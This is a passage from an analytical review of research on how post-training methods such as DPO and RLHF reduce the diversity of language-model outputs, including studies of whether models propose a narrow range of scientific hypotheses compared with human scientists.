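Z would be very expensive to compute, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, Rafailov and colleagues therefore arrive at the DPO loss

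L = −log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With enough comparisons, covering all the answers, and a network flexible enough to fit them, the minimum is the same π\* as in RLHF. The majority result and the typicality result then apply to DPO as well.

Real datasets fall short of this. If only one rater judges each pair, every observed majority is 100 per cent. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, and no value of β limits that gap. It stops growing when training ends or when other pairs pull the same network in a different direction.

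RLHF and DPO also update the model differently. RLHF learns from answers that the model generates during training, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, and its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the DPO objective doesn't control where the probability taken from a rejected answer goes.

When training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, the lost probability often goes to the answer that was already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. For example, a model might assign four answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and store one adjustable score, or logit, for each. If a rater rejects the fourth answer, one downward gradient step of size 1 lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises the other three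 by their own probabilities, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09. The most likely answer gets the biggest increase, so the new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The second and third answers each lose about a third of their probability, although nobody judged them.

The squeezing effect is stronger when the rejected answer was less likely to begin with, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). In DPO, it can even lower the probability of the answers that raters chose, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* describes. The gap between chosen and rejected answers still widens, because the rejected answers' probability falls faster. *SPS* (2026) derives the same sharpening for reinforcement learning whenever an update lowers the probability of an unlikely answer. A real network shares its parameters among all answers,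 so the four-answer calculation shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

### When narrowing has to happen

The optimum must be narrower than the reference distribution if the rewards are not all equal and rank the answers in the same order as the reference probabilities do. If the answers are listed from most to least probable, tuning multiplies each one's probability by a factor no larger than the factor for the answer above it, so probability can only move towards the top. The first electrolyte example meets this condition. Typicality bias among equally good answers also meets it, whatever the values of α and β, as long as the reference model doesn't already give them equal probability. The optimum must also be narrower when a single answer has the highest reward and β is small enough, unless the reference model had already collapsed.

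Otherwise the optimum can be as wide as the reference distribution, or wider. If all rewards are equal, exp(r/β) is the same for every answer and the optimum is the reference distribution itself. If raters slightly favour the rarer electrolytes, the rewards might be 0.50 for the garnet, 0.55 for NASICON and 0.59 for the neglected material. At β = 0.1 the three then end up almost equally likely, and the effective number rises from 2.80 to 3.00. But at β = 0.01 the same rewards give the neglected material 97 per cent of the probability, so a preference for novelty can also concentrate probability on one answer.

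Verifiable rewards are in between. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common correct method 30 per cent of the time and by a rare correct method 2 per cent of the time, and fails the rest of the time. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 uses the common method about 94 per cent of the time and the rare one about 6 per cent. The ratio is still 15 to 1, but the rare method appears about three times as often as before. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse by design, because the objective never raises the rare method's probability relative to the common one's. It is fair to criticise the objective for missing a chance to correct the imbalance, but the imbalance came from the reference model.

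The formula also applies to whole texts, and a hypothesis can be worded in many ways. Its probability is proportional to the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all those wordings. If raters cared only about tidy formatting, and every hypothesis were equally likely to come in a tidy version, tuning would narrow the wording without changing the relative probabilities of the hypotheses. So a proof that tuning must narrow a model's answers doesn't show that it must narrow its hypotheses. That happens only if raters reward some hypotheses more than others, or reward a style that some hypotheses fit better.

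Actual training rarely reaches the optimum, and it can leave the model's outputs either more or less concentrated than the optimum would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimum keeps the two numbers in their original ratio. Yet across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary rewards ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. This may be partly because the penalty is weak. If the reference model had chosen 1 in 60 per cent of its valid answers, the penalty for always choosing 1 would be about 0.005 at β = 0.01, compared with a reward of 1.

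*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason why training might overshoot. Sometimes a network can't reproduce π\* exactly with any parameters, so training ends at a different model. When β is small, even a slight gain in the share of valid answers outweighs any loss of closeness to the original model. A narrow model that is nearly always right then scores higher than a broad one that sometimes errs. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

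Training can also leave a model far from the collapse that a low β would suggest. GX-Chen and colleagues tuned Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended questions with an ordinary reward model and counted how many functionally different answers it gave to each question. The average was 4.01 before tuning and 3.88 or 3.96 afterwards, depending on the algorithm, with a standard error of about 0.25.

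## How much diversity is lost, and at which training stage

In theory, preference tuning can narrow a model's answers a lot, a little or not at all, so premise 1 has to rest on measurements. Researchers usually take a model whose developer saved a copy after each stage of training, ask every copy the same questions many times, and compare how varied each copy's answers are.

In an early study of summarisation, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared seven-billion-parameter models after supervised fine-tuning and again after RLHF. Wording and meaning both varied less after RLHF. Summaries of the same text became more alike, and so did summaries of different texts. Because the comparison was with supervised fine-tuning, the result concerns the preference step itself. But it covers only one kind of task and doesn't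 show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) examined every step of a typical pipeline. It reports that the supervised and reward-based steps affected diversity differently, and that the effects also depended on whether diversity was measured in next-token predictions or in finished texts.

### Thirteen versions of one model

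In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues made the fullest comparison so far, using 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model, three are from the reasoning line (Think), and three are from the conversational line (Instruct). Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in that order. The other six are RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

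The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt (usually 500 per task), the researchers sampled 16 answers and calculated the mean distance between their embeddings. For the reasoning models, they compared only the final answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

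| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains, fell from about 3.4 for 16 answers from the base model to about 1.8 for 16 from either finished model. In both training lines, the largest drop came during supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO, the preference-tuning stage, so preference tuning was not the main cause of the loss.

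For the model in the Instruct row, the developers started from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model, and gave it a second round of supervised fine-tuning on different examples. Diversity fell to 38 per cent of the base level after the first round, rose to 62 per cent after the second, and fell to 39 per cent after DPO.

The Instruct line's losses also vary considerably between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the seven tasks where supervised fine-tuning had reduced diversity by less than 38 points, DPO reduced it by a further 19 to 63. On the other eight, DPO never reduced diversity by more than 15 points, and on grade-school mathematics it increased it by 21. DPO seems to have reduced diversity mainly where a lot remained, so more of the loss might have been attributed to DPO if it had come before supervised fine-tuning.

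Four of the tasks are open-ended: general requests, story prompts and two collections of conversations used to test whether a model imposes one perspective. These are probably the tasks most similar to proposing a hypothesis. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the Instruct line's diversity on them by 47 to 65 points, and DPO reduced it by 2 to 15.

### Why imitation narrows a model

If the examples used for supervised fine-tuning vary little, the model's answers will too. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the examples for Think, and Karouzos and colleagues say these two models come from related training lineages. The 2.2 million examples for Instruct came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. The researchers conclude that the narrowness of the Think examples caused the steep early drop, and they advise developers who value variety not to rely on only one or two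 models to write the examples.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The Instruct set also leaves out the reasoning and adds exercises in calling software tools, and it was used to train a model that had already learned from the other set. A cleaner test would train two copies of the base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from twenty. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of this kind to future work.

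The paper also tests one rival explanation, that reasoning before answering pushes a model towards the same answer each time. When the Think models had to answer without reasoning, their accuracy fell but their diversity mostly stayed low. The paper reports that diversity did not recover on any task, which is slightly overstated. On summaries of Reddit posts, its own figures show the finished model's diversity doubling from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Those summaries were also much worse, with a judge model preferring them to the reference summaries 13 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent. On most tasks, though, the narrowing appears to be in the model's weights and not in the format of its replies.

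Better training examples may only delay the loss of diversity. The Instruct line had far more diversity than the Think line before DPO, but slightly less afterward. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the examples affect when and how sharply diversity falls, but that raising its final level would probably require a different training objective.

### What it costs to skip the early stages

The RL-Zero models, which skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO, kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity but are much less useful than the finished Think and Instruct models. They got between 50 and 61 per cent of grade-school mathematics problems right at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. On a test of following instructions, they averaged about 49 per cent, compared with 45 for the base model and 79 for Think. When compared with the base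 model's stories, a judge model chose RL-Zero's about half the time and those of Think and Instruct 97 per cent of the time.

RL-Zero mostly kept the base model's variety by remaining a lot like the base model. One partial exception is a variant that its developers trained for longer with rewards for working code. Its first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 1.6 to 66.5 per cent. The spread of its answers also rose slightly, though this includes the programs that failed.

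The loss of diversity also varied with the type of reward. RL-Zero models rewarded for following checkable instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for writing code that passed its tests kept 88 per cent.

### Other models, other measures

Llama 3.1 is a useful second case because the Tülu 3 project released versions of it after each training stage. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested those versions on tasks where being unpredictable helps. One was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who could see the model's probabilities and always played the move that beat its most likely choice. In another, the model picked a hiding place and the opponent searched the place it was most likely to pick. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random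 player would score 0 in the first game and about 71 in the second.

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8 billion parameters | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70 billion | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |
| Hide and seek, 8 billion | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
| Hide and seek, 70 billion | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |

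DPO increased predictability more than supervised fine-tuning did in rock-paper-scissors, but supervised fine-tuning increased it more in hide and seek. In both games, at both model sizes, the model was clearly more predictable after DPO than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. This is better evidence that preference tuning reduces diversity than the Think line provides.

West and Potts also asked the models for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, as people do. Seven was also the base model's most common answer, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning exaggerated an existing bias. The mathematics predicts this when rewards don't counteract the reference model's biases.

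In their poetry contests, people compared short poems from the 70-billion-parameter base model and two tuned models on four topics. On every topic, people judged the base model's poem the most original and a tuned model's poem the most pleasant. Across the poems, the overall preference ranking correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. A reward model trained on such judgments would not learn to favour originality. With only four contests, this evidence is suggestive at best.

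*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger loss of diversity. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and sorted the answers into clusters. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 clusters per question, and the finished version averaged 3.58.

This result is less informative than it looks. The clustering grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters, regardless of meaning. Liu also cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a smaller test on 50 questions, the finished model averaged 3.02 clusters with that limit and 8.30 with a 200-token limit. Some of that rise is mechanical, because longer texts share fewer letter pairs, but the gap clearly depends a lot on short answers. The comparison also covers all of post-training, because Qwen's developers did not release the intermediate versions.

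Liu did have intermediate versions of two other models. For Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, the average number of clusters fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and to 8.01 after DPO. Each stage reduced the average by about the same amount, but Liu names DPO as the main cause because the share of questions with all ten answers in one cluster rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent after fine-tuning and to 4 per cent after DPO. Those percentages represent only three and eight of the 200 questions, which is weak evidence for blaming one stage over the other.

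The smaller Tülu 3 model averaged 9.46, 9.02 and 9.31, so it lost almost no letter-pair diversity over the whole of post-training. Yet the same model did very badly at hide and seek. Its training recipe may reduce diversity less than Zephyr's, as Liu suggests, but letter pairs could also have missed a narrowing of meaning like the one in Olmo 3's stories, which happened even as the wording became more varied.

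Murthy and colleagues came closer to isolating preference tuning. In four of their five pairs of models, both models had been trained to follow instructions, and only one had also been preference-tuned. Across the pairs with usable answers, the preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 lower on the colour-association measure, on which people average 15.8. In a second test, the researchers asked simulated people questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch, then estimated the probability that they held more than one concept of the same thing. Preference tuning lowered that probability by about 0.08. Among real people, the probability is 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

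The effect was statistically clear but not very large. At higher sampling temperatures, the tuned Gemma model was no less diverse than the model it was paired with. The pairs are also imperfectly matched, because in two of them different organisations fine-tuned the models from a common base, presumably on different examples.

### When every method gets the same one-sided lesson

These comparisons all use models as their developers trained them, so the training method and the data change together. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer controlled the data in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts personal choice first and one that puts the group first. For each of six cultural values, they trained some models to favour one side and some to favour the other. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1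 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

The favoured side came to dominate the models' answers under all three methods. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose it on nearly every new question after training on a small fraction of the data. This bias carried over to areas of life absent from the training questions, and to answers in the models' own words. One-sided training data therefore narrows a model whether or not the method uses preferences. The researchers made the data one-sided on purpose, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a commercial developer's training narrows a model.

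Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still give the other view when the prompt described it and told them to answer accordingly. The models followed this instruction less often as training went on, and a weaker penalty for diverging from the original model made this worse in both RLHF and DPO. Few of the failures were open refusals. In most cases, the model could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the description. Training the models further on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default preference in place.

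In these experiments, tuning reduced both the variety a model shows by default and its latent diversity, which a user has to work to draw out. A chemist may therefore not be able to recover the lost variety just by asking for unfashionable materials. The loss was slower in free-form answers, and some models that would no longer pick the other side's option could still argue for it in their own words. The questions were about values, so steering a model towards a neglected scientific hypothesis may be easier or harder.

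### Are the missing answers just the bad ones?

Measured diversity may fall only because post-training removes bad answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this explanation to Lake, Choi and Durrett's *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025).

Some of the best evidence that preference tuning can increase useful diversity comes from Shypula and colleagues, who gave Llama models from different training stages 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. On both kinds of task, preference-tuned models produced more results per attempt that were acceptable and different from each other than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning did. The programming results are stronger evidence because the story results depend on a GPT model's judgments of quality and similarity.

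But the same study found some narrowing. Among valid programs, those from preference-tuned models varied less in what they did. The tuned models were still more diverse overall because many more of their programs ran.

When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the drop in diversity remained on the instruction-following test, 57 to 64 per cent on three sets of mathematics problems, 38 per cent on the programming benchmark MBPP and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval.

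The 38 per cent reported for MBPP may actually be the share due to removed errors, because subtracting the researchers' published averages gives 62 to 65 per cent. The structural distance between correct MBPP programs supports this reading. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. The low HumanEval figure depends on a small set of problems, probably easy ones with few sensible solutions, because the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems even with 16 attempts at each.

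In mathematics there was also little variety to lose. The base model's correct answers to grade-school problems had a Vendi score of only 1.7, compared with about 1.3 for the finished Think model. Having fewer ways to write out a solution hardly matters to someone who only wants the answer.

For discovery, it matters more whether a model still gives a correct answer when asked repeatedly. On algebra, geometry and instruction following, the finished models were more likely than the base model to give at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. But on TruthfulQA, the base model gave a correct answer at least once on 28.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 19.3 per cent for Think and 19.6 per cent for Instruct, although the finished models' first attempts were nearly as accurate as the base model's. Part of that loss occurred during DPO, which lowered the figure from 21.5 to 13.8 per cent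 in the Think line and from 24.0 to 20.8 per cent in the Instruct line. Reinforcement learning then reversed most of that drop in the Think line.

On this benchmark, post-training removed true answers as well as false ones, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that only bad answers disappear. The questions were written to elicit misconceptions, so the familiar answer is often wrong, and critics worry about the same situation in science. However, this is one benchmark, its answers were already known, and every model scored low on it.

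Measuring diversity by the distance between answers can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose a tuned model lists the same four electrolytes in every reply, while a base model names one of those four at random. The tuned model's replies would look almost identical, yet each would give a chemist four candidates instead of one. A tuned model that recommended the same single electrolyte every time would get the same low diversity score, so telling the two cases apart requires counting the ideas in each answer.

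### Whether "preference tuning" is the right name

The evidence supports Premise 1 well for post-training as a whole, but less well for preference tuning in particular. In most of the models that researchers have compared before and after post-training, the answers became more alike, and on several tasks the correct answers did too. DPO accounts for about a third of the net loss of diversity in Olmo 3's Instruct line and about 6 per cent in the Think line. In Zephyr, DPO reduced diversity about as much as supervised fine-tuning did, and in Tülu 3 the result depends on the measure.

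Preference tuning still causes some of the loss. After supervised fine-tuning, it further reduced the variety of summaries in Kirk and colleagues' study and made the Llama models easier to beat at both games. The size of its effect depends on the data and on how much variety remains when it begins. Replacing only the DPO step in the Think recipe with a step that doesn't reduce variety would probably recover very little.

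Preference tuning may also reduce diversity indirectly. The GPT models that wrote examples for Olmo 3 had been preference-tuned, so a model trained to imitate them could pick up the narrowing during supervised fine-tuning. The table would then list that loss under supervised fine-tuning instead of preference tuning. None of these experiments can detect this effect. A test would need to fine-tune two copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts, with one set of answers from preference-tuned teacher models and the other from the same teachers before preference tuning.

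## Whether models propose a narrow range of scientific hypotheses

Post-training makes stories, summaries and guesses more alike, but premise 2 is about hypotheses, and premise 3 requires different models to narrow in the same way. In 2026, four research groups collected many scientific ideas from finished models and measured how much the ideas varied. Three of the groups also compared them with human scientists' ideas.

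### Do different models propose the same hypotheses?

One of the four groups borrowed its method from a study of everyday chatbot use. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They put 100 such requests to more than 70 models, sampled 50 answers from each model, and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the largest group of answers called it a river.

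Bisht and colleagues applied this method to science. They used twelve models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and 102 recent papers, 50 from a workshop on AI for materials discovery and 52 from the journal PLOS Biology. Each model read each paper and proposed one new hypothesis that went beyond it, repeating the task ten times per paper. For comparison, the models also read a summary of each paper's experiments and tried to work out which hypothesis the scientists were testing. The researchers expected much more agreement on this question because it has a definite answer. The table gives the average similarity between two hypotheses about the same paper.

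| | Same model | Same provider, different models | Different providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the hypothesis, materials | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Recovering the hypothesis, biology | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| New hypothesis, materials | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| New hypothesis, biology | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

New hypotheses from different providers were almost as similar as repeated answers from one model. Ten hypotheses from ten different models had a Vendi score of 3.6 in materials science, compared with 2.9 for ten from a single model. In biology the scores were 3.1 and 2.6. Bisht and colleagues conclude that a research community gains only limited variety by consulting several AI systems instead of asking one system repeatedly.

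These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different hypotheses about the same paper would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) raised this problem about Jiang and colleagues' original study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. From the original answers, they picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Two answers to one request share a topic, vocabulary and format, so an encoder places them close together even if the ideas differ. The original study still showed some convergence, because its pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

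Bisht and colleagues used the same encoder, and their figures for different providers, 0.64 and 0.69, are below the level Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. The Vendi scores have the same problem. Ten hypotheses that all had a similarity of 0.70 to one another would score about 3.2, even if no two proposed the same thing, so scores of 3.1 and 3.6 can't show that ten models have only three or four ideas between them.

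The typical similarity between different ideas may be lower for one-sentence hypotheses than for chatbot answers, but Bisht and colleagues did not measure it for hypotheses about the same paper. They did find that hypotheses about different materials papers had an average similarity of 0.39. Switching providers closes only a quarter of the gap between that figure and 0.72, the similarity of hypotheses from one model. But if different hypotheses about one paper typically had a similarity of 0.60, switching providers would close two thirds of the gap between one model's answers and completely different ideas, and consulting several models would look worthwhile.

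The instructions probably also made the models' hypotheses more similar. They required a hypothesis "grounded in a gap or open question identified in the paper", and a paper usually contains only a few of those. Ten biologists given the same instructions might also have proposed similar hypotheses, but the experiment had no human participants.

The largest of the four studies, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reduces the first problem by comparing groups that all worked on the same material. The researchers began with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used a model to extract the scientific puzzle and background from each preprint, and removed anything that gave away the authors' own hypotheses. They then had 26 models propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone, for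 a survey in which authors rated the ideas. Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two were "deep research" systems that search the web.

The chat models' hypotheses about the same paper were the most alike. The reasoning models differed more from one another, from the chat models and from the human authors. Since every group addressed the same puzzles, a shared topic can't explain why the chat models were more alike. A shared writing style could explain it, because the comparison again relied on embeddings. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from one company were more alike than models from different companies, and in the table above the difference is only 0.02.

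The evidence for premise 3 is moderate. Finished chat models overlap more than you would expect from separate brands, but none of these studies counted how many distinct hypotheses a laboratory gains by asking a second model.

### Are the ideas narrower than those in published papers?

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas with human papers from the same 155 research areas in 12 fields. For each idea, a model received the titles and abstracts of five related "seed" papers. The researchers generated the ideas with five language models and five methods, and asked for novel ideas in every method. The simplest method was a single prompt. The other four, called agent frameworks, had models revise their own ideas, pass them through stages of checking, discuss them in roles such as postdoc and student, or enter them in a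 tournament.

They guarded against differences in style better than the other groups did. Before calculating embeddings, they had one model restate the research question and method of every idea and human paper in the same format. They then measured breadth as the average cosine distance between ideas in one research area, and compared it with the breadth of the seed papers. They also measured how far each idea was from the average of its five seed papers, and compared this with the distance for later papers that cited at least one of the seeds.

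| | Breadth | Distance from seed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist (self-revision) | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent (staged checking) | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory (discussion in roles) | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Co-Scientist (tournament) | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| All machine-made ideas | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |

Agent Laboratory, which was prompted for ideas "unlike anything seen before", produced the ideas furthest from the seed papers but also the least varied. A model's ideas can evidently differ from the seed papers and still resemble each other. Combining models didn't add much variety either. Ideas from different language models were 0.570 apart on average, still less than the human figure.

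Mathematics was the only field in which the machine-made ideas were more spread out than the human papers, and the difference (0.008) was too small to count as real. Even there, the ideas stayed closer to the seeds than later human papers did.

The breadth gap is small, and the set-up may account for part of it. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to lie between them, and averages of five papers vary less than single papers do. A human writing a proposal from the same five abstracts would tend to do the same. The distance comparison is even less fair, because a later paper might cite one seed paper in passing but be about something else.

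The size of the gaps is also uncertain. Tang and Yang report overall gaps of 0.045 for breadth and 0.088 for distance, but their gaps for the 12 fields average only about 0.030 and 0.064. Biology is the only field with a distance gap as large as 0.088, so the overall figure can't be an average over fields. The direction of the results seems more reliable than their size, since all five frameworks and all five models had less breadth than the human papers.

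Two further measures are more ambiguous. The machine-made ideas covered 28.5 per cent of the keywords that were most common in their field the following year, while the later human papers covered 36.5 per cent. The machine-made ideas also tended to resemble papers with fewer citations. These results could mean that models miss where a field is heading, but a model that proposed good, neglected ideas would also score low. The citation measure is also weak, because a human paper's citations had a correlation of only about 0.16 with those of its 20 nearest neighbours.

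More tellingly, 90.4 per cent of the ideas used a method absent from the seed papers but only 10.5 per cent addressed a new question, according to other language models that labelled them. If this pattern held, models given papers about lithium garnets would suggest new ways to improve the garnets' conductivity but seldom suggest investigating whether improving another property would matter more. However, Tang and Yang don't report the same percentages for human papers, and most human papers also address questions that somebody else has raised.

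### What kinds of ideas are missing?

Chen and colleagues classified ideas using their lists of seven motivations and seven methods. They started with 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from Nature Communications. For each paper, a language model identified the few earlier papers that most directly led to it. Nine models each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one new study, which the researchers compared with the study that human scientists had done.

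The most common motivation in the models' proposals was that two bodies of work had remained separate and should be connected. This motivated 12.1 per cent of the human studies and 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of the proposals, depending on the model. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1 per cent of the human studies and 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of the proposals. On the 0-to-1 entropy scale, human motivations scored 0.926 and the models' scored between 0.550 and 0.758. The gap was smaller for methods, where humans scored 0.920 and the models between 0.723 and 0.879.

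The researchers summarized each idea from two of the models in one sentence and looked at its main verb. The verb was "integrate" in 34.2 per cent of these models' ideas and 2.35 per cent of the human ones, while "replace" was the verb in 0.92 per cent of the models' ideas and 9.13 per cent of the human ones. In battery research, for example, a model might propose combining a garnet with a polymer, while a chemist might propose removing the one element that makes the garnet unstable.

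The prompt may have caused the models' preference for bridging and synthesis. Chen and colleagues told each model that it was "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and asked it to find gaps across the papers it had received. They tried other prompts and report that the preference did not seem sensitive to the wording. But the task itself still encourages combination, because someone given six abstracts and asked for one idea will naturally look for a way to connect them. The human scientists had no such list, and they had months to discover that their first idea didn't work.

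In a test with 1,000 papers, two of the models worked from their own summaries of the full earlier papers instead of the abstracts, and their mix of ideas moved further from the human mix. For the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas that would have to change motivation to match the human mix rose from 37.6 to 43.0 per cent.

#### Reasoning before answering

Extra reasoning narrowed the mix further. Qwen3-8B gave the bridging motivation in 71.1 per cent of its proposals with thinking mode on, compared with 49.7 per cent with it off, and its entropy for motivations fell from 0.658 to 0.481. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's mix also narrowed, but by less. This seems to contradict Bao and colleagues, who found that reasoning models produced more varied output.

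Both results could be right because the studies measured different things. Bao and colleagues measured how much several models' hypotheses about one paper differed, while Chen and colleagues measured how often one model used the same type of idea across thousands of papers. A reasoning model could propose connecting a more unusual pair of things, even if nearly all its ideas were still proposals to connect two things.

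Chen and colleagues made the cleaner comparison because they switched reasoning on and off in the same model, but they did so with only two models. Bao and colleagues compared different models, which also differ in size, training data and post-training. Their measure of how much of the "idea space" each group covers is also fragile, because they reduced the embeddings to two or three dimensions with t-SNE, a mapping method that often distorts distances. A second mapping method gave the same result, but it can distort distances too. Bao and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about whether reasoning models propose as wide a range of ideas as humans.

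#### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

Bao and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect null hypotheses, which predict no effect, no relationship or no difference. Human authors proposed them infrequently, and all 26 models proposed them even less often. The deep research systems also rarely proposed them, although they could have looked up why a null result would be interesting.

This gap is in what the hypotheses claim, so style can't explain it, and a field needs null hypotheses to test its popular claims. However, the human rate may be somewhat inflated because the human hypotheses came from finished preprints, and some researchers may have written a null hypothesis into the introduction after finding no effect.

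Together, these studies support the first half of premise 2. Models favour certain types of idea much more than published scientists do, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence from embedding distances. The second half, that some of the missing hypotheses are worth testing in a laboratory, still rests mostly on argument, because none of these studies tested them. Null hypotheses are the best candidate.

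### What caused the narrowness?

None of the four groups compared a base model with its tuned version on hypotheses, so their results cannot show that preference tuning caused the narrowness. Bisht and colleagues used only finished products, and they describe their results as "consistent with" the effect of preference tuning. Bao and colleagues used chat models, reasoning models and search systems. Tang and Yang list one model only as Llama-3.1-8B, but it was probably the tuned version, because a model without post-training would be unlikely to complete their long multi-step prompts. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues use "base model" to mean a finished model with its thinking mode off.

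The closest published tests don't directly measure whether preference tuning narrows the range of hypotheses models propose. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base models with their official instruction-tuned versions in two families, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It reports a substantial drop in diversity of meaning after post-training, but the models were writing stories that began "Once upon a time", not proposing hypotheses. *Sparks of Science* (2025) compares hypotheses from Llama models before and after supervised fine-tuning on ideas drawn from scientific papers. Automated judges mostly rated the fine-tuned models' hypotheses as more feasible and less novel. However, the training didn't use preferences, and the judges picked the better hypothesis from each pair, so the results don't show how varied the hypotheses were as a set.

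Jiang and colleagues left the cause of the convergence open, but one of their findings makes preference tuning a plausible contributor. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings noticeably less well among answers that people had rated about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, the formula for the optimum implies that tuning will push the language model towards that answer. Preference tuning could therefore contribute to the convergence, but at least four other explanations are also plausible.

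#### Shared pretraining text

Developers train their models on much the same web pages, books and papers, so base models may tend to propose the same ideas, such as LLZO, before any tuning. This would explain why Bao and colleagues found no sign that models from the same company resemble each other more than models from different companies do. But they point out that post-training methods have also converged across companies, so the finding doesn't help decide whether the similarity comes from pretraining data or post-training.

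The two causes can also work together. Pretraining would determine which hypothesis a model proposes most often, and tuning would make the model propose it even more often, much as tuned models exaggerated the base model's preference for the number 7.

#### Unpublished negative results

Scientists tend not to publish failed experiments, so few appear in models' training data. Bao and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation for why models propose so few null hypotheses, and it doesn't involve preference tuning.

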